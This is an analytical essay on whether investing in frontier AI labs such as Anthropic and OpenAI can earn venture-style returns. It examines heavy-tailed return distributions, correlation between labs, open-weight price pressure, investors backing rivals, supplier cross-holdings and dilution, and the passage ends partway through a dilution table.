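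In a simplified version of Cochrane's method, every company lists as soon as its value has grown tenfold. Every recorded return is then 10x, whether half of all companies get that far or one in a thousand. But the record also shows how many companies list each year. If 10 percent list in the first year, then 10 percent of companies grew at least tenfold in a year. In the full model, Cochrane replaces the fixed threshold with a probability of exit that rises gradually with a company's value. He then estimates the distribution of returns that best explains the recorded returns, the failures and the timing of the exits.

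Before the correction, the average gain from investment to exit was 698 percent, or about 8x. After it, the average was 59 percent a year. Cochrane puts these numbers side by side, but the first is the total gain over however long the exit took, and the second is a yearly rate. The uncorrected gains can be converted to yearly rates, but their average is then 3.7 billion percent, because a company that doubles in two weeks has an astronomical yearly return.

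Log returns, which measure growth as if it compounded continuously, are less sensitive to such cases and allow a fairer comparison. The average log return was 72 percent a year before the correction and 15 percent after it, almost the same as the S&P 500's 15.9 percent over the period.

The corrected results still support premise 2. A typical investment grew about as fast as the stock market, but a few enormous gains made the average return far higher. Pastor and Veronesi's argument about uncertain growth involves the same asymmetry. Cochrane got similar results after dropping all data after 1997, and also after treating every company still private as worthless. However, the 59 percent average return is before fund fees, and the smallest Nasdaq stocks had similarly high averages in those years, so Cochrane doubts that venture capital is special.

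*Risk and return characteristics of venture capital-backed entrepreneurial companies* (2011) applies a more general correction and finds higher risk than earlier studies did, and lower returns after adjusting for market risk.

Norwegian tax records allow a more direct check because they cover share purchases in nearly all new companies, including those that never attracted venture money. Kisseleva, Mjøs and Robinson (2025) used them in *Evaluating Selection Bias in Early-Stage Investment Returns* to follow companies founded between 2004 and 2018. Venture-backed companies had an average multiple of 2.6x measured at financing rounds, but 2.0x after accounting for failures.

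Kisseleva and colleagues also identified a wider group of companies that looked promising at founding, for example because they had an English name or were near a large university city. The average multiple in this group was around 1.6x, while the median company barely returned the money invested. Under the harshest assumptions about companies that stopped reporting data, investors in the group lost 30 percent on average. So part of the high return on venture-backed companies comes from looking only at those that attracted venture investors.

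### Power laws and the tail index

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average. The usual model of a heavy tail is the power law. If m is the smallest possible multiple, the chance that an investment returns more than x is:

chance of more than x = (m ÷ x)^k

The exponent k is the tail index, which sets how fast extreme outcomes become rarer as they get larger. A multiple ten times as large is a hundred times rarer with an index of 2, but only ten times rarer with an index of 1.

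The tail index also determines whether the distribution has a finite average. If we sort outcomes into bands of 1x to 10x, 10x to 100x and so on, an index of 1 means that each band has a tenth of the probability of the one before but contains multiples ten times as large. Every band then adds the same amount to the average, and since the bands never end, the average is infinite. If the index is above 1, each band adds less than the one before, and the total is finite.

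The variance, the standard measure of spread, depends on squared outcomes and is finite only if the index is above 2. If the index is between 1 and 2, the average is finite but the variance isn't, so the usual formulas for an average's margin of error fail.

Many papers report the exponent of the density, the curve whose height shows how common each outcome is, rather than the tail index. The density exponent is always one higher than the tail index. Othman's 2020 estimate of 2.3 for AngelList's profitable investments is a density exponent, so the tail index is 1.3. A distribution with that tail index has a finite average but infinite variance.

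Whether venture returns follow a power law is less certain. The main alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the multiple follows a bell curve. It also produces large winners, but its average and variance are always finite. Cochrane found that it fitted the older data well. Othman found that it matched AngelList's winners up to about 10x but predicted too few larger ones and made returns above 100x virtually impossible. Too few investments return well over 10x to settle the question, although those outcomes affect the average most.

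With an index close to 1, past averages are a poor guide even when the true average is finite. Most samples contain too few of the rare giant wins, while an occasional sample contains one that distorts its average. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) calculates that with an index around 1.14, an average needs more than a billion times as many observations as it would under a bell curve to be equally reliable. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) calculates that, for almost the same index, it takes 100 trillion observations to match the reliability of 30 under a bell curve. The two estimates are far apart, but both require far more observations than there have ever been venture deals.

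### How the average depends on the largest wins

In *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction* (2023), Farina, Arpaia and colleagues at the venture firm Moonfire looked for a power law that roughly matched the Correlation, AngelList and Horsley Bridge data along with their own. They settled on an exponent of 2.05 and a minimum multiple of 0.35x. In their formula, 2.05 is the exponent of the density, so the tail index is 1.05. Reading 2.05 as the tail index would give an average multiple of only 0.7x.

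With an index of 1.05, 67 percent of investments lose money and 3 percent return more than 10x, which is close to Correlation's results. The average multiple is the index divided by the index minus one, times the minimum:

1.05 ÷ 0.05 × 0.35 = 7.35

An average of 7.35x would be a spectacular return, but it depends on outcomes that nobody has seen. If outcomes above some limit L count for nothing, the average becomes:

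7.35 × (1 − (0.35 ÷ L)^0.05)

Farina and colleagues use a gentler limit in their simulations and count any larger outcome as if it had landed exactly on the limit. Both versions give averages far below 7.35x:

| Largest multiple | Average if larger outcomes count for nothing | Average if larger outcomes count at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50x | 1.6x | 1.9x |
| 1,000x | 2.4x | 2.6x |
| No limit | 7.4x | 7.4x |

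About 58 percent of the unlimited average of 7.4x comes from investments that return more than 20,000x. Farina and colleagues believe the first outside investor in Google earned roughly that multiple, one of the largest returns in recent history. In the fitted distribution, about one investment in 100,000 exceeds it. Even 21,000 investments drawn from that distribution would typically average only about 3x, so a record as long as Correlation's couldn't confirm the 7.4x average or rule it out.

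Farina and colleagues raise two objections to their own fit. First, its minimum return of 0.35x is unrealistic, since most losing investments return nothing. The average loser in the fitted distribution returns 56 cents on the dollar, but AngelList data they cite suggest 19 cents. Using 19 cents would lower every average in the table by about 0.25x, so the 1.6x would become roughly 1.4x. Second, returns cannot be unlimited. They write that the largest returns of the past two decades have ranged from 50x to 1,000x.

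The limit on the multiple also affects how much diversification helps. Farina and colleagues simulated 100,000 funds for each portfolio size from 1 to 300 investments. With no limit, larger portfolios were much more likely to double their money. With a limit of 50x, the chance of doubling rose until a fund held about 40 investments and then fell, because the average return in that case is below 2x and larger funds tend to finish closer to the average.

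A small change in the index also matters. When Farina and colleagues raised the density exponent from 2.05 to 2.3 to represent a worse market, larger portfolios became more likely to lose money, and the unlimited average fell from 7.4x to 1.5x. Othman's estimate for AngelList was also 2.3, but it covered only profitable investments, so it doesn't show how many lose money. Still, the difference between 2.05 and 2.3 is small enough that an investor could easily have the wrong figure.

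### The chance of owning a winner

Even if the average is attractive, a small portfolio can easily miss the investments that produce it. If each of n bets has the same chance p of becoming a winner, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of holding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that no bet wins. The table gives the result when each bet's chance of winning, p, is 2 percent, 4 percent (the share of Correlation's financings that returned 10x or more), or a much more optimistic 20 percent.

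| Chance that one bet wins | 5 bets | 10 bets | 20 bets | 50 bets | 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% | 64% | 87% |
| 4% | 18% | 34% | 56% | 87% | 98% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

An investor in frontier labs may be able to buy only five or ten of them. To have a 90 percent chance of at least one winner, each bet needs a 37 percent chance of success if there are five, 21 percent if there are ten, and 2.3 percent if there are a hundred. In the earlier example of Anthropic's March 2025 round, the break-even probability was about 19 percent. Five independent bets with that chance would leave the investor with no winner 35 percent of the time, even though every purchase was fairly priced.

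The formula overstates the chance of a winner if the labs tend to succeed or fail together. *Beyond Picking Winners* (Liang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) finds that this correlation doesn't change a portfolio's expected result but makes extreme results more common.

Othman's simulations show how a small portfolio can return little even when the average return is good. Othman repeatedly drew ten investments at random from the 1,808 on AngelList. Putting the same amount into all 1,808 beat 66 percent of the ten-investment portfolios, or 74 percent after fees on both. The most common result for a small portfolio was a slight gain, well below the average for the whole market. A few small portfolios did far better, and the best of 50,000 usually returned about 19x.

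Small portfolios have sometimes done very well. The venture firm Kleiner Perkins made 17 investments from its first fund, in 1972, and two of them, Tandem and Genentech, each returned over 100 times the money invested. The two produced 90 percent of the fund's returns, according to Startup-Book's *Venture capital is not even a home run business* (2016). But people remember this fund because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence of what a portfolio of 17 investments usually earns.

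Big wins are also concentrated among a few investors. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) studied more than 100,000 people who had worked at US venture firms. Fewer than 40 percent of those who had made any investments ever had a success, and 5 percent of venture capitalists generated 90 percent of the profits. The paper reports signs of lasting skill, since education and work experience help predict results. But heavy-tailed returns would concentrate profits considerably even if everyone were equally skilled, so the 90 percent figure alone doesn't show how much skill matters.

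*Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (Othman, 2019) recommends buying a stake in every credible startup at the seed stage, usually a company's first outside funding, because even a skilled investor will eventually miss the best one. In ten-year simulations, fewer than 10 percent of investors who picked their deals beat this approach. Few investors could buy into thousands of startups, but there are so few frontier labs that a large investor with good access might own stakes in most of them. Such an investor would be unlikely to miss the winner among today's labs, but would still need the gain on that stake to cover the cost of all the others.

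### Less room for a large company to grow

The earlier an investor buys, the larger that gain can be. In Kauffman Fellows' *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019), an interview about the same research, Othman estimates that an investor may give up a 5,000x return by missing the best seed deal, but perhaps 5x by missing a good deal at Series D, typically the fourth large round. Startups tend to grow fastest in their first years, and a seed investor's money has longer to compound. Othman found a tail of returns so heavy that the average was infinite, but only at the seed stage and only after companies had been growing for a little over five years.

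Cochrane's data show the same pattern, though less strongly. The corrected average return fell from 71 percent a year for first rounds to 51 percent for fourth rounds, and the average log return fell from 19 percent to slightly below zero. Of the fourth-round companies, 31 percent went public, compared with 17 percent of first-round companies, but the share that went out of business was 9 percent in both groups.

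Buying more shares in a company as its price rises can weaken a portfolio. Farina and colleagues simulated funds that kept half their money for second investments at three times the original price. When these funds reinvested in every company, they were much less likely to earn high multiples and more likely to lose money. Reinvesting only in promising companies reduced the damage.

The limit on the multiple now matters in practice for the largest labs. Someone who bought into Anthropic at a $61.5 billion valuation in March 2025 needed it to reach $615 billion for a 10x return, ignoring dilution. A buyer at $965 billion needs $9.65 trillion for 10x and about $48 trillion for 50x. If $20 trillion is the most any company could be worth, the later buyer can make at most about 21x. With that limit, the distribution fitted by Farina and colleagues has an average return of only 1.6x, or about 10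 percent a year over five years and 5 percent over ten.

That average is a rough illustration. Farina and colleagues warn that later investments follow completely different distributions, with less risk and less upside. A large lab with billions in revenue is probably less likely to become worthless than a two-founder startup that has only a pitch.

But lower potential gains mean that a larger share of the bets has to succeed. Suppose an investor requires 20 percent a year for five years, or about 2.5x across the portfolio, and every bet that doesn't win becomes worthless. If winners return 50x, 5 percent of the money has to go into winners, close to the share in Horsley Bridge's data. If winners return 5x, which would already take a $965 billion company to $4.8 trillion, half of the money has to go into them.

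## How closely the fortunes of AI labs move together

AI labs sell similar products to many of the same customers and depend on the same few chip factories, so an investor who owns six of them may have far fewer than six independent chances of success. Premise 3, however, assumes that labs succeed or fail independently, or at least do so often enough. An investor who can own only five or ten labs, and needs a large share of them to succeed, would want that to be true.

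### Counting independent bets

Correlation (ρ) measures how closely two outcomes move together. It is 1 if they always move in step, 0 if there is no tendency either way, and negative if one tends to do well when the other does badly. Suppose an investor puts equal sums into n bets with the same spread of possible returns, and every pair has the same correlation. The variance of the average return is then:

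variance of one bet × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

For unrelated bets, the variance would be that of one bet divided by n. Asking how many unrelated bets would give the same variance as the correlated ones leads to:

effective number of bets = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Six labs with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 6 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.7 independent bets. Adding more labs would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 here.

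| Labs held | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 30 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The 0.5 correlation between labs is an assumption. Estimating it would require many price movements for each lab, and private labs get a new price only a few times a year. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly only since 19 November 2026, and SpaceX's shares reflect rockets and satellites as well as xAI.

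Correlation between labs doesn't change a portfolio's expected return, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the parts are related. Suppose a portfolio is split equally among six labs, each of which has a 20 percent chance of returning 10x and otherwise returns nothing. The expected multiple is 2x at any correlation, but the standard deviation is about 1.6x if the labs are independent and 3.1x if the correlation between each pair is 0.5.

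The labs' outcomes would have a correlation of 0.5 if, for example, a single event decided the fate of all six labs half the time, and each lab succeeded or failed independently the other half. The chance of owning no winner would then rise from 26 percent to 53 percent, and the chance that all six win would rise from less than 0.01 percent to 10 percent. So correlation matters most to an investor, such as a pension fund, that needs to avoid losing most of its money.

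The effective number of bets describes only the spread of the average return. Putting 1.7 into the formula for the chance of owning at least one winner would give the wrong answer, because that chance depends on exactly how the failures coincide. The effective number also assumes finite variance, but a power law with a tail index below 2 has infinite variance. This is less of a problem for the largest labs, because there is a limit to how much a company already worth $1 trillion can grow.

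### Simulated portfolios of 40 deals

Liang and colleagues tried to estimate the correlation between venture investments and its effect on a portfolio. They used 9,255 deals with known outcomes, about 9 percent of which were successes, and sorted the deals by the founder's experience, the company's location and its market.

The model uses a Gaussian copula, which lets deals succeed together more often without making any single deal more likely to succeed. Each deal gets a hidden score drawn from a bell curve and succeeds if the score falls below a cutoff. For a deal with a 10 percent chance of success, the cutoff is the value that 10 percent of scores fall below. The model correlates the scores of similar deals, so if one score is low, the other is more likely to be low too, but each score still falls below its own cutoff as often as before. Banks use the same method to estimate how many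 borrowers might default at once.

Liang and colleagues chose the correlations that best matched how often both deals in a pair had succeeded. Then they simulated 50,000 portfolios of each kind, with and without correlation. These are their results for 40 deals that are all in AI:

| Result | Independent deals | Correlated deals |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of successes | 4.28 | 4.29 |
| Standard deviation | 1.94 | 3.75 |
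| At least one success | 98.9% | 92.5% |
| At least three successes | 81.9% | 61.3% |
| Ten or more successes | 0.8% | 10.1% |

The average result hardly changes, but very bad and very good results become much more common. The variance is about 3.7 times as large, so the 40 deals carry as much risk as roughly 11 independent ones. The formula for the effective number shows that an average correlation of only 0.07 is enough to cause this, because 40 deals form 780 pairs.

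Spreading the 40 deals over several markets made little difference. The deals averaged 4.44 successes, with a standard deviation of 3.77 and a 64 percent chance of at least three successes. If the estimated correlations are right, companies in other markets may protect an AI investor less than hoped.

Those estimates are the weak part of the study. Liang and colleagues assigned each deal's chance of success by a rule instead of estimating it from the data. The rule mostly gave first-time founders a chance between 5 and 12 percent and repeat founders a chance between 12 and 20 percent, but the repeat founders in the data succeeded 32 percent of the time. A model with probabilities that low can't explain why so many pairs of repeat founders both succeeded unless it adds correlation.

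The full-sample figures are weak evidence that the AI deals were unrelated. Of these deals, 12.08 percent succeeded. If they were unrelated, both members of a pair would succeed 1.46 percent of the time (12.08 percent squared), which is also the rate in the data. But counting all the pairs in one undated list of outcomes will almost always give this result, even if a boom or a crash did link the deals. The simulations illustrate well what correlation does, but they don't establish how much of it there is.

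Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities are constructed and that their sample is selected, with a success rate of 9 percent compared with about 2 percent for venture deals generally. Their model allows for a shock that hits every deal at once, such as a change in interest rates, but the estimate for it was zero. They attribute this to the model's inability to separate such a shock from other correlations, and don't conclude that common shocks are absent. A common shock is probably the largest worry for frontier labs. The simulations also count successes, not returns, so a 3x return counts the same as a 300x return.

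### What the labs are all exposed to

Without a reliable estimate of the correlation, an investor can still look for factors that would make the labs rise or fall together. The most obvious candidate is demand for AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (June 2026) described companies that were starting to notice the size of their AI bills. One consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. If customers like that one decide to use less AI, revenue could fall at every lab.

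Chip supply is another shared risk. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic's prospectus lists among its risks a dependence on the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and on high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make. TSMC also manufactures chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google, so a lab can't escape the risk by switching between those designers. In a mild shortage, labs that had reserved capacity might gain on those that hadn't, but a war over Taiwan would hurt them all.

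The labs also raise money from the same markets. Soon after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful and cheap model, SpaceX shares were 49 percent below their peak and 15 percent below their listing price. Axios called SpaceX a "momentum comp" for OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning that investors use its shares partly to judge the mood about the two labs. Dina reports that Anthropic's shares fell 8.5 percent on 20 November 2026, their second day of trading, at the end of the Nasdaq's worst week since early 2020.

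Expectations for the two largest labs have also fallen together. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts Anthropic's valuation at the offering at about $1.5 trillion, down from an expected $2 trillion, and reports that OpenAI had reduced the valuation it was seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion. Two companies in one season are weak evidence, but we would expect this pattern if investors price each lab against the other.

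Regulation could raise or lower the value of every lab. Strict limits on training would probably lower it. Limits on freely available models might raise it, because those models could reduce what the labs can charge.

### Free models and the price of AI

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can reduce the labs' profits even if few customers switch to them. Suppose a task is worth $20 to a customer, running an open model costs $1, and a lab's better model would save the customer another 50 cents. The customer will pay the lab at most $1.50. If the next open model matches the lab's, the most the lab can charge falls to $1. Patience (2026) makes this argument in *Patience on AI*, writing that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price."

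Some large companies benefit from cheap models. In October 2026, Patience reports, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which runs on two Apple desktop computers. Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model, and earns nothing directly from it. Nvidia can also afford to offer good models cheaply because it mainly aims to sell chips, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*.

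After Kimi K3 came out, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Microsoft, Meta and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz signed a public letter supporting open-weight models. Nvidia and Microsoft own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz has backed OpenAI. Axios suggests that the signatories expect open models to increase demand for their other businesses. If so, some of the labs' shareholders have less to fear from cheap AI than an investor who owns only labs.

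There are also good reasons to doubt the threat. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model in early 2025, the Axios writer suggested that it could be an "extinction-level event" for venture firms that had bet everything on the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic then released much better models and greatly increased their revenue. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of only six to twelve months, but that customers stay because replacing a model is a lot of work. It says that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has 54 percent of the business coding market and is now built into customers' software pipelines and compliance rules.

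Anthropic's results also fit the more optimistic view. Dina reports that in the third quarter of 2026 it earned $1.72 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing power, up from 68 cents a year earlier. That ratio would probably have improved less if open models had already put a tight limit on prices. But the quarter ended before Meta's release, and business customers may take a year or more to change suppliers. The evidence so far counts against an imminent collapse in prices, but it is a weaker guide to prices over the five or ten years that matter to a venture investor.

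### One lab's gain as another's loss

The correlation between labs rises with shared exposure and falls with rivalry. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz says the company struggled relative to OpenAI, partly because customers disliked some Claude models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. An investor who owned both labs would have lost less from Anthropic's difficulties than one who owned only Anthropic.

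In the extreme case, exactly one of six labs wins a prize of known size, and each is equally likely to win. The correlation between any two labs is then −0.2, which makes the denominator in the formula for the effective number zero. The effective number is therefore infinite, and the portfolio has no risk, because an investor who owns 1 percent of every lab is certain to receive 1 percent of the prize.

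An investor who owns the same percentage of all six labs could still lose money, because the labs' combined profits may be worth less than the stakes cost. A lab's value depends on the sector's total profit and the share of it the lab keeps. Owning all the labs equally removes the uncertainty about how that profit is divided among them, but none of the uncertainty about how large it will be.

Two cases show how much the total matters. Suppose an investor buys 0.1 percent of Anthropic at $1.5 trillion and 0.1 percent of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, for a combined $2.75 billion. Suppose also that in five years the market values each lab at 25 times its yearly profit, and neither has issued new shares.

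**One lab keeps the profits.** One of the two labs earns the AI sector's entire profit of $250 billion a year, and the other becomes worthless. The winner is worth $6.25 trillion. The investor gets back $6.25 billion whichever lab wins, which is about 2.3x the original investment, or nearly 18 percent a year. Someone who had bought only OpenAI would have either made 5x or lost everything.

**Customers keep the gains.** AI is just as useful and widely used, but the two labs and the makers of open models keep undercutting each other's prices. Each lab earns $25 billion a year, which would still make it one of the most profitable companies in the world. Together they are worth $1.25 trillion, so the investor gets back 45 cents on the dollar.

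If these were the only two possibilities, an investor who required a 15 percent annual return would need to be about 86 percent sure of the first. The two labs would have to earn roughly $220 billion a year between them to provide that return, and about $110 billion for the investor to break even. Dilution would raise both figures. Investing in more labs wouldn't avoid this problem, because each new lab adds to the cost as well as to the share of the profit.

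The first case also assumes that the winner is in the portfolio. Google and Meta both build frontier models, and an investor who holds only the specialised labs gets little or nothing if either company, or a lab that nobody has founded yet, takes the profits. Owning the sector would mean buying Alphabet and Meta too, whose investors mostly pay for advertising businesses.

Whether one lab will take most of the profit is uncertain. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), a winner-take-all market is unlikely, and most large institutions will probably hold the whole group much as they would hold an index. But Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's stock-market filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can "close the loop" by using AI to build better AI. If that is right, a small lead could grow into a very large one.

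### Investors who back rivals

Many investors have bought into competing labs, which venture firms used to consider a conflict of interest. At least 95 investors hold stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a PitchBook tally reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026). OpenAI has roughly 230 investors and Anthropic roughly 300. The tally includes some who bought shares from employees or earlier investors. SoftBank, by contrast, concentrated its money in OpenAI.

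Some firms spread their bets more widely. TBPN Digest's *Sequoia, Lightspeed, and Dragoneer hold stakes* (2025), which summarizes a broadcast and so is not the strongest source, lists five labs in which the investment firm Dragoneer had stakes by April 2025: OpenAI, Thinking Machines, xAI, Mistral and Safe Superintelligence. At a correlation of 0.5 between labs, the five stakes provide about as much diversification as 1.7 independent bets. That is still more protection than a single stake offers, but Dragoneer gives up the higher return it might have earned by putting all the money into the best of the five.

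Investors hold rival labs partly because they fear missing the winner. Karan Mehandru of Madrona Venture Group told The New York Times, which first published the Inquirer's article, that few large funds want to say "We missed both". The labs also need so much money that they can't be choosy about its source. Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) describes the two labs as increasingly relying on an overlapping group of investors. Mascarenhas, in *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, compares the approach to buying an index fund of technology stocks. The comparison somewhat overstates the diversification, since an index fund holds hundreds of companies in many industries.

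The old norm against backing competitors made sense when a venture firm took a large stake and helped to run the company. Accel owned 11.4 percent of Facebook when it listed, Benchmark owned 11 percent of Uber, and each had a partner on the company's board. A director of one lab could hardly advise its main competitor as well. Few venture firms have stakes of that size in OpenAI or Anthropic, and in PoweredByAI's *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead* (2026), one investor says that nobody objects any more as long as the firm has no board seat. But funds affiliated with BlackRock joined Anthropic's $30 billion round even while Adebayo Ogunlesi, a senior managing director at BlackRock, sat on OpenAI's board.

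Confidential information is the harder problem, because private companies give their shareholders information that would be useful to rivals. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in 2024, it asked the investors to stop backing Anthropic, xAI, Perplexity and Safe Superintelligence, The Information reported. The request was not binding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later denied threatening to bar anyone from future rounds. But he said investors who made "non-passive investments" in rivals would lose access to OpenAI's confidential business information, according to PoweredByAI.

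Sound Ventures, run by the talent manager Guy Oseary, got permission from both Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, before it invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Other firms had backed only one of the two as of February 2026, with Menlo Ventures investing in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI.

An investor who loses access to information about a lab has a harder time judging whether to fund its next stage. A firm that spreads its money over five rivals may learn less about each one, so it gains some diversification but becomes less able to stop funding a lab in time.

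An investor who owns two rivals also has different interests from an investor who owns one. If Anthropic wins a customer from OpenAI by cutting its price, the labs' combined revenue falls, and an investor in both shares in the smaller total. Such investors would be better off if the labs competed less fiercely, but they have little power to make that happen. At Anthropic, the founders' single special share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, and a separate trust elects the majority of the board.

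### Suppliers that own their customers' shares

The companies that sell chips and computing power to the labs have also become some of their largest shareholders. When Anthropic listed its shares, seven of these companies bought another $26.0 billion of stock in a private sale at the public price of $83 a share, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November. Cape Fear Advisors went through the final prospectus to match each purchase with the buyer's business:

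| Buyer | Shares bought | Connection with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | Sells it cloud computing; owns 13.4% after the purchase |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | Makes AI chips |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Hardware agreement under which AMD is to buy up to $5 billion of stock |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | Lease with about $125.2 billion of rent over five years |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | Anthropic owes it at least $47.2 billion through June 2033 |
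| Micron | $1.0 billion | One of three makers of high-bandwidth memory |
| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | Its parent manufactures the chips |

Amazon did not take part in this sale but has a larger stake. It owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic after the offering and holds notes that will either convert into about 1.5 billion more shares or, if they don't convert in time, be repaid in cash.

Critics call this circular financing, because a supplier gives money to a customer who uses it to buy the supplier's products. Baker (2026), in *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia*, argues that a substantial part of what Anthropic pays Amazon and Alphabet for computing comes from those two companies, either directly through their investments or indirectly because those investments reassured everyone else. Baker sees nothing wrong with investing in a promising customer.

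The direct part of the argument looks weaker after the listing. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from the seven suppliers, so the suppliers provided about 22 percent of the new money. Their $26 billion covers only about 3 percent of Anthropic's roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. Broadcom's $1 billion is less than 1 percent of the rent it expects. The indirect effect is harder to rule out, since nobody can observe what other investors would have paid if Amazon and Google had not invested.

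The greater concern for a portfolio is that these stakes tie together companies that look separate. If Anthropic does badly, Amazon loses sales and its Anthropic stake loses value. Each $10 fall in Anthropic's share price reduces the paper value of Amazon's existing shares and notes by about $35 billion. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in OpenAI as well, so a large loss on one lab could make them less willing to fund the other. Someone who owns both labs and buys Amazon and Nvidia to diversify is partly buying the same risk again.

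Google's position is more mixed because it competes with the labs it invests in. If Claude takes customers from Google's Gemini models, Google's stake in Anthropic offsets some of the loss. The stake would not help much if open-weight models drove down the prices of both Claude and Gemini. The suppliers also gain no formal control over Anthropic. They bought Class N shares, which according to Anthropic's filing carry no votes and belong mainly to "strategic business partners".

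Outside investors can't easily tell how far these connections go. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings from 2026 and counted eighteen relationships between Anthropic and the companies that supply it, invest in it or house its computers. Both sides named the relationship in only four cases. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but the prospectus doesn't mention Akamai.

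## How much of a lab's success reaches the investor

An investor can own shares in the most successful lab and still earn far less than its growth suggests. Premise 4 is that enough of a lab's success reaches the investor. The investor's return depends heavily on the purchase price, and later share issues, other investors' contract terms and managers' fees can reduce it.

### The price of entry

Anthropic's Series A round in May 2021 valued the company at $623 million, according to Forge Global's *Anthropic stock*. Before dilution, an investor in that round needed the company to reach $6.2 billion for a 10x return. An investor who bought at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion would need it to reach nearly $10 trillion, more than six times its value when it went public six months later.

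The venture statistics depend on multiples that a late buyer probably can't get. In the earlier example based on Horsley Bridge's records, a portfolio doubled because 4.5 percent of the money returned about 27x. If the investor had bought the same winners late and made 5x on them, the portfolio would have returned 1.03x. Late-stage companies fail less often, which should make up some of the difference, but the early-stage records don't show how much.

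A lab can therefore be an excellent company but a poor investment. PitchBook used the phrase "Quality confirmed. Price pending" to sum up its view of Anthropic at a $965 billion valuation.

### The case for large rounds

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz is more hopeful about large funds and large rounds. *The Case for Scaling Venture* (Torenberg, 2026) presents the firm's reply to Roelof Botha of the rival firm Sequoia, who had argued that the number of big winners each year is roughly fixed, so extra money only increases competition for the same few companies. Torenberg answers that about 150 companies a year now reach $100 million in revenue, up from about 15, and that the most a startup could plausibly be worth has risen from $1 billion to $1 trillion or more. The paper also argues that many of the best companies need billions for chips or laboratories, and that because companies stay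 private for longer, an investor can wait until a company has proved itself and still earn a venture-style return.

Anthropic's recent history supports this last point. Investors bought shares in March 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion, which would once have seemed far too high for a venture return. By May 2026 their shares had risen more than tenfold in price.

But larger winners raise an investor's multiple only if entry prices rise more slowly than exit values. Torenberg concedes that entry prices have risen but says outcomes have grown far more. That may well be true of the past two decades, but an investor who buys in at a $965 billion valuation gains only about 4 percent if the company reaches $1 trillion. Waiting for proof that a company will succeed can also raise the entry price. Garfinkle reports that the valuation of the coding company Cursor rose from $2.6 billion at the end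 of 2024 to $29.3 billion within a year, so an investor who waited paid up to eleven times as much for the same percentage stake.

Similarly, a tenfold rise in the number of successful companies contradicts Botha's claim that the supply is fixed, but it helps investors only if the money competing for those companies grew less than tenfold. Torenberg doesn't compare the two growth rates.

The essay's most direct evidence is that the top firms have kept earning high multiples as they grew, and that some have returned more than ten times a $1 billion fund. Torenberg doesn't name those funds, and $1 billion is small compared with the AI rounds. A firm that wants to triple a $15 billion investment needs its companies to be worth a combined $450 billion if it owns 10 percent of each at the exit, or $4.5 trillion if it owns 1 percent. Investing $1 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation bought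 about 0.1 percent of the company.

Torenberg makes a good case that labs need large rounds and that large funds are useful to founders. That doesn't mean investors in those funds will earn what earlier venture investors did, and Andreessen Horowitz has an interest in that conclusion because it collects fees on the money it manages.

### Dilution over three rounds

If investors put $50 billion into a company worth $50 billion, its post-money valuation is $100 billion. The valuation has doubled, but the existing shares have gained nothing, because the increase is simply the new investors' cash. The ratio of two valuations therefore overstates what an early investor earned. The correct formula is:

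investor's multiple = (later valuation ÷ entry valuation) × share of the stake kept after dilution

Forge Global's share prices show how much difference this made to someone who bought into Anthropic in March 2025 and bought nothing in the next three rounds:

| Round | Post-money valuation | Price per share | Ratio of valuations | Investor's actual multiple | Share of original stake kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
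| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $56.09 | 1.0x | 1.0x | 100% |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $140.97 | 3.0x | 2.5x | 84% |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $259.14 | 6.2x | 4.6x | 75% |
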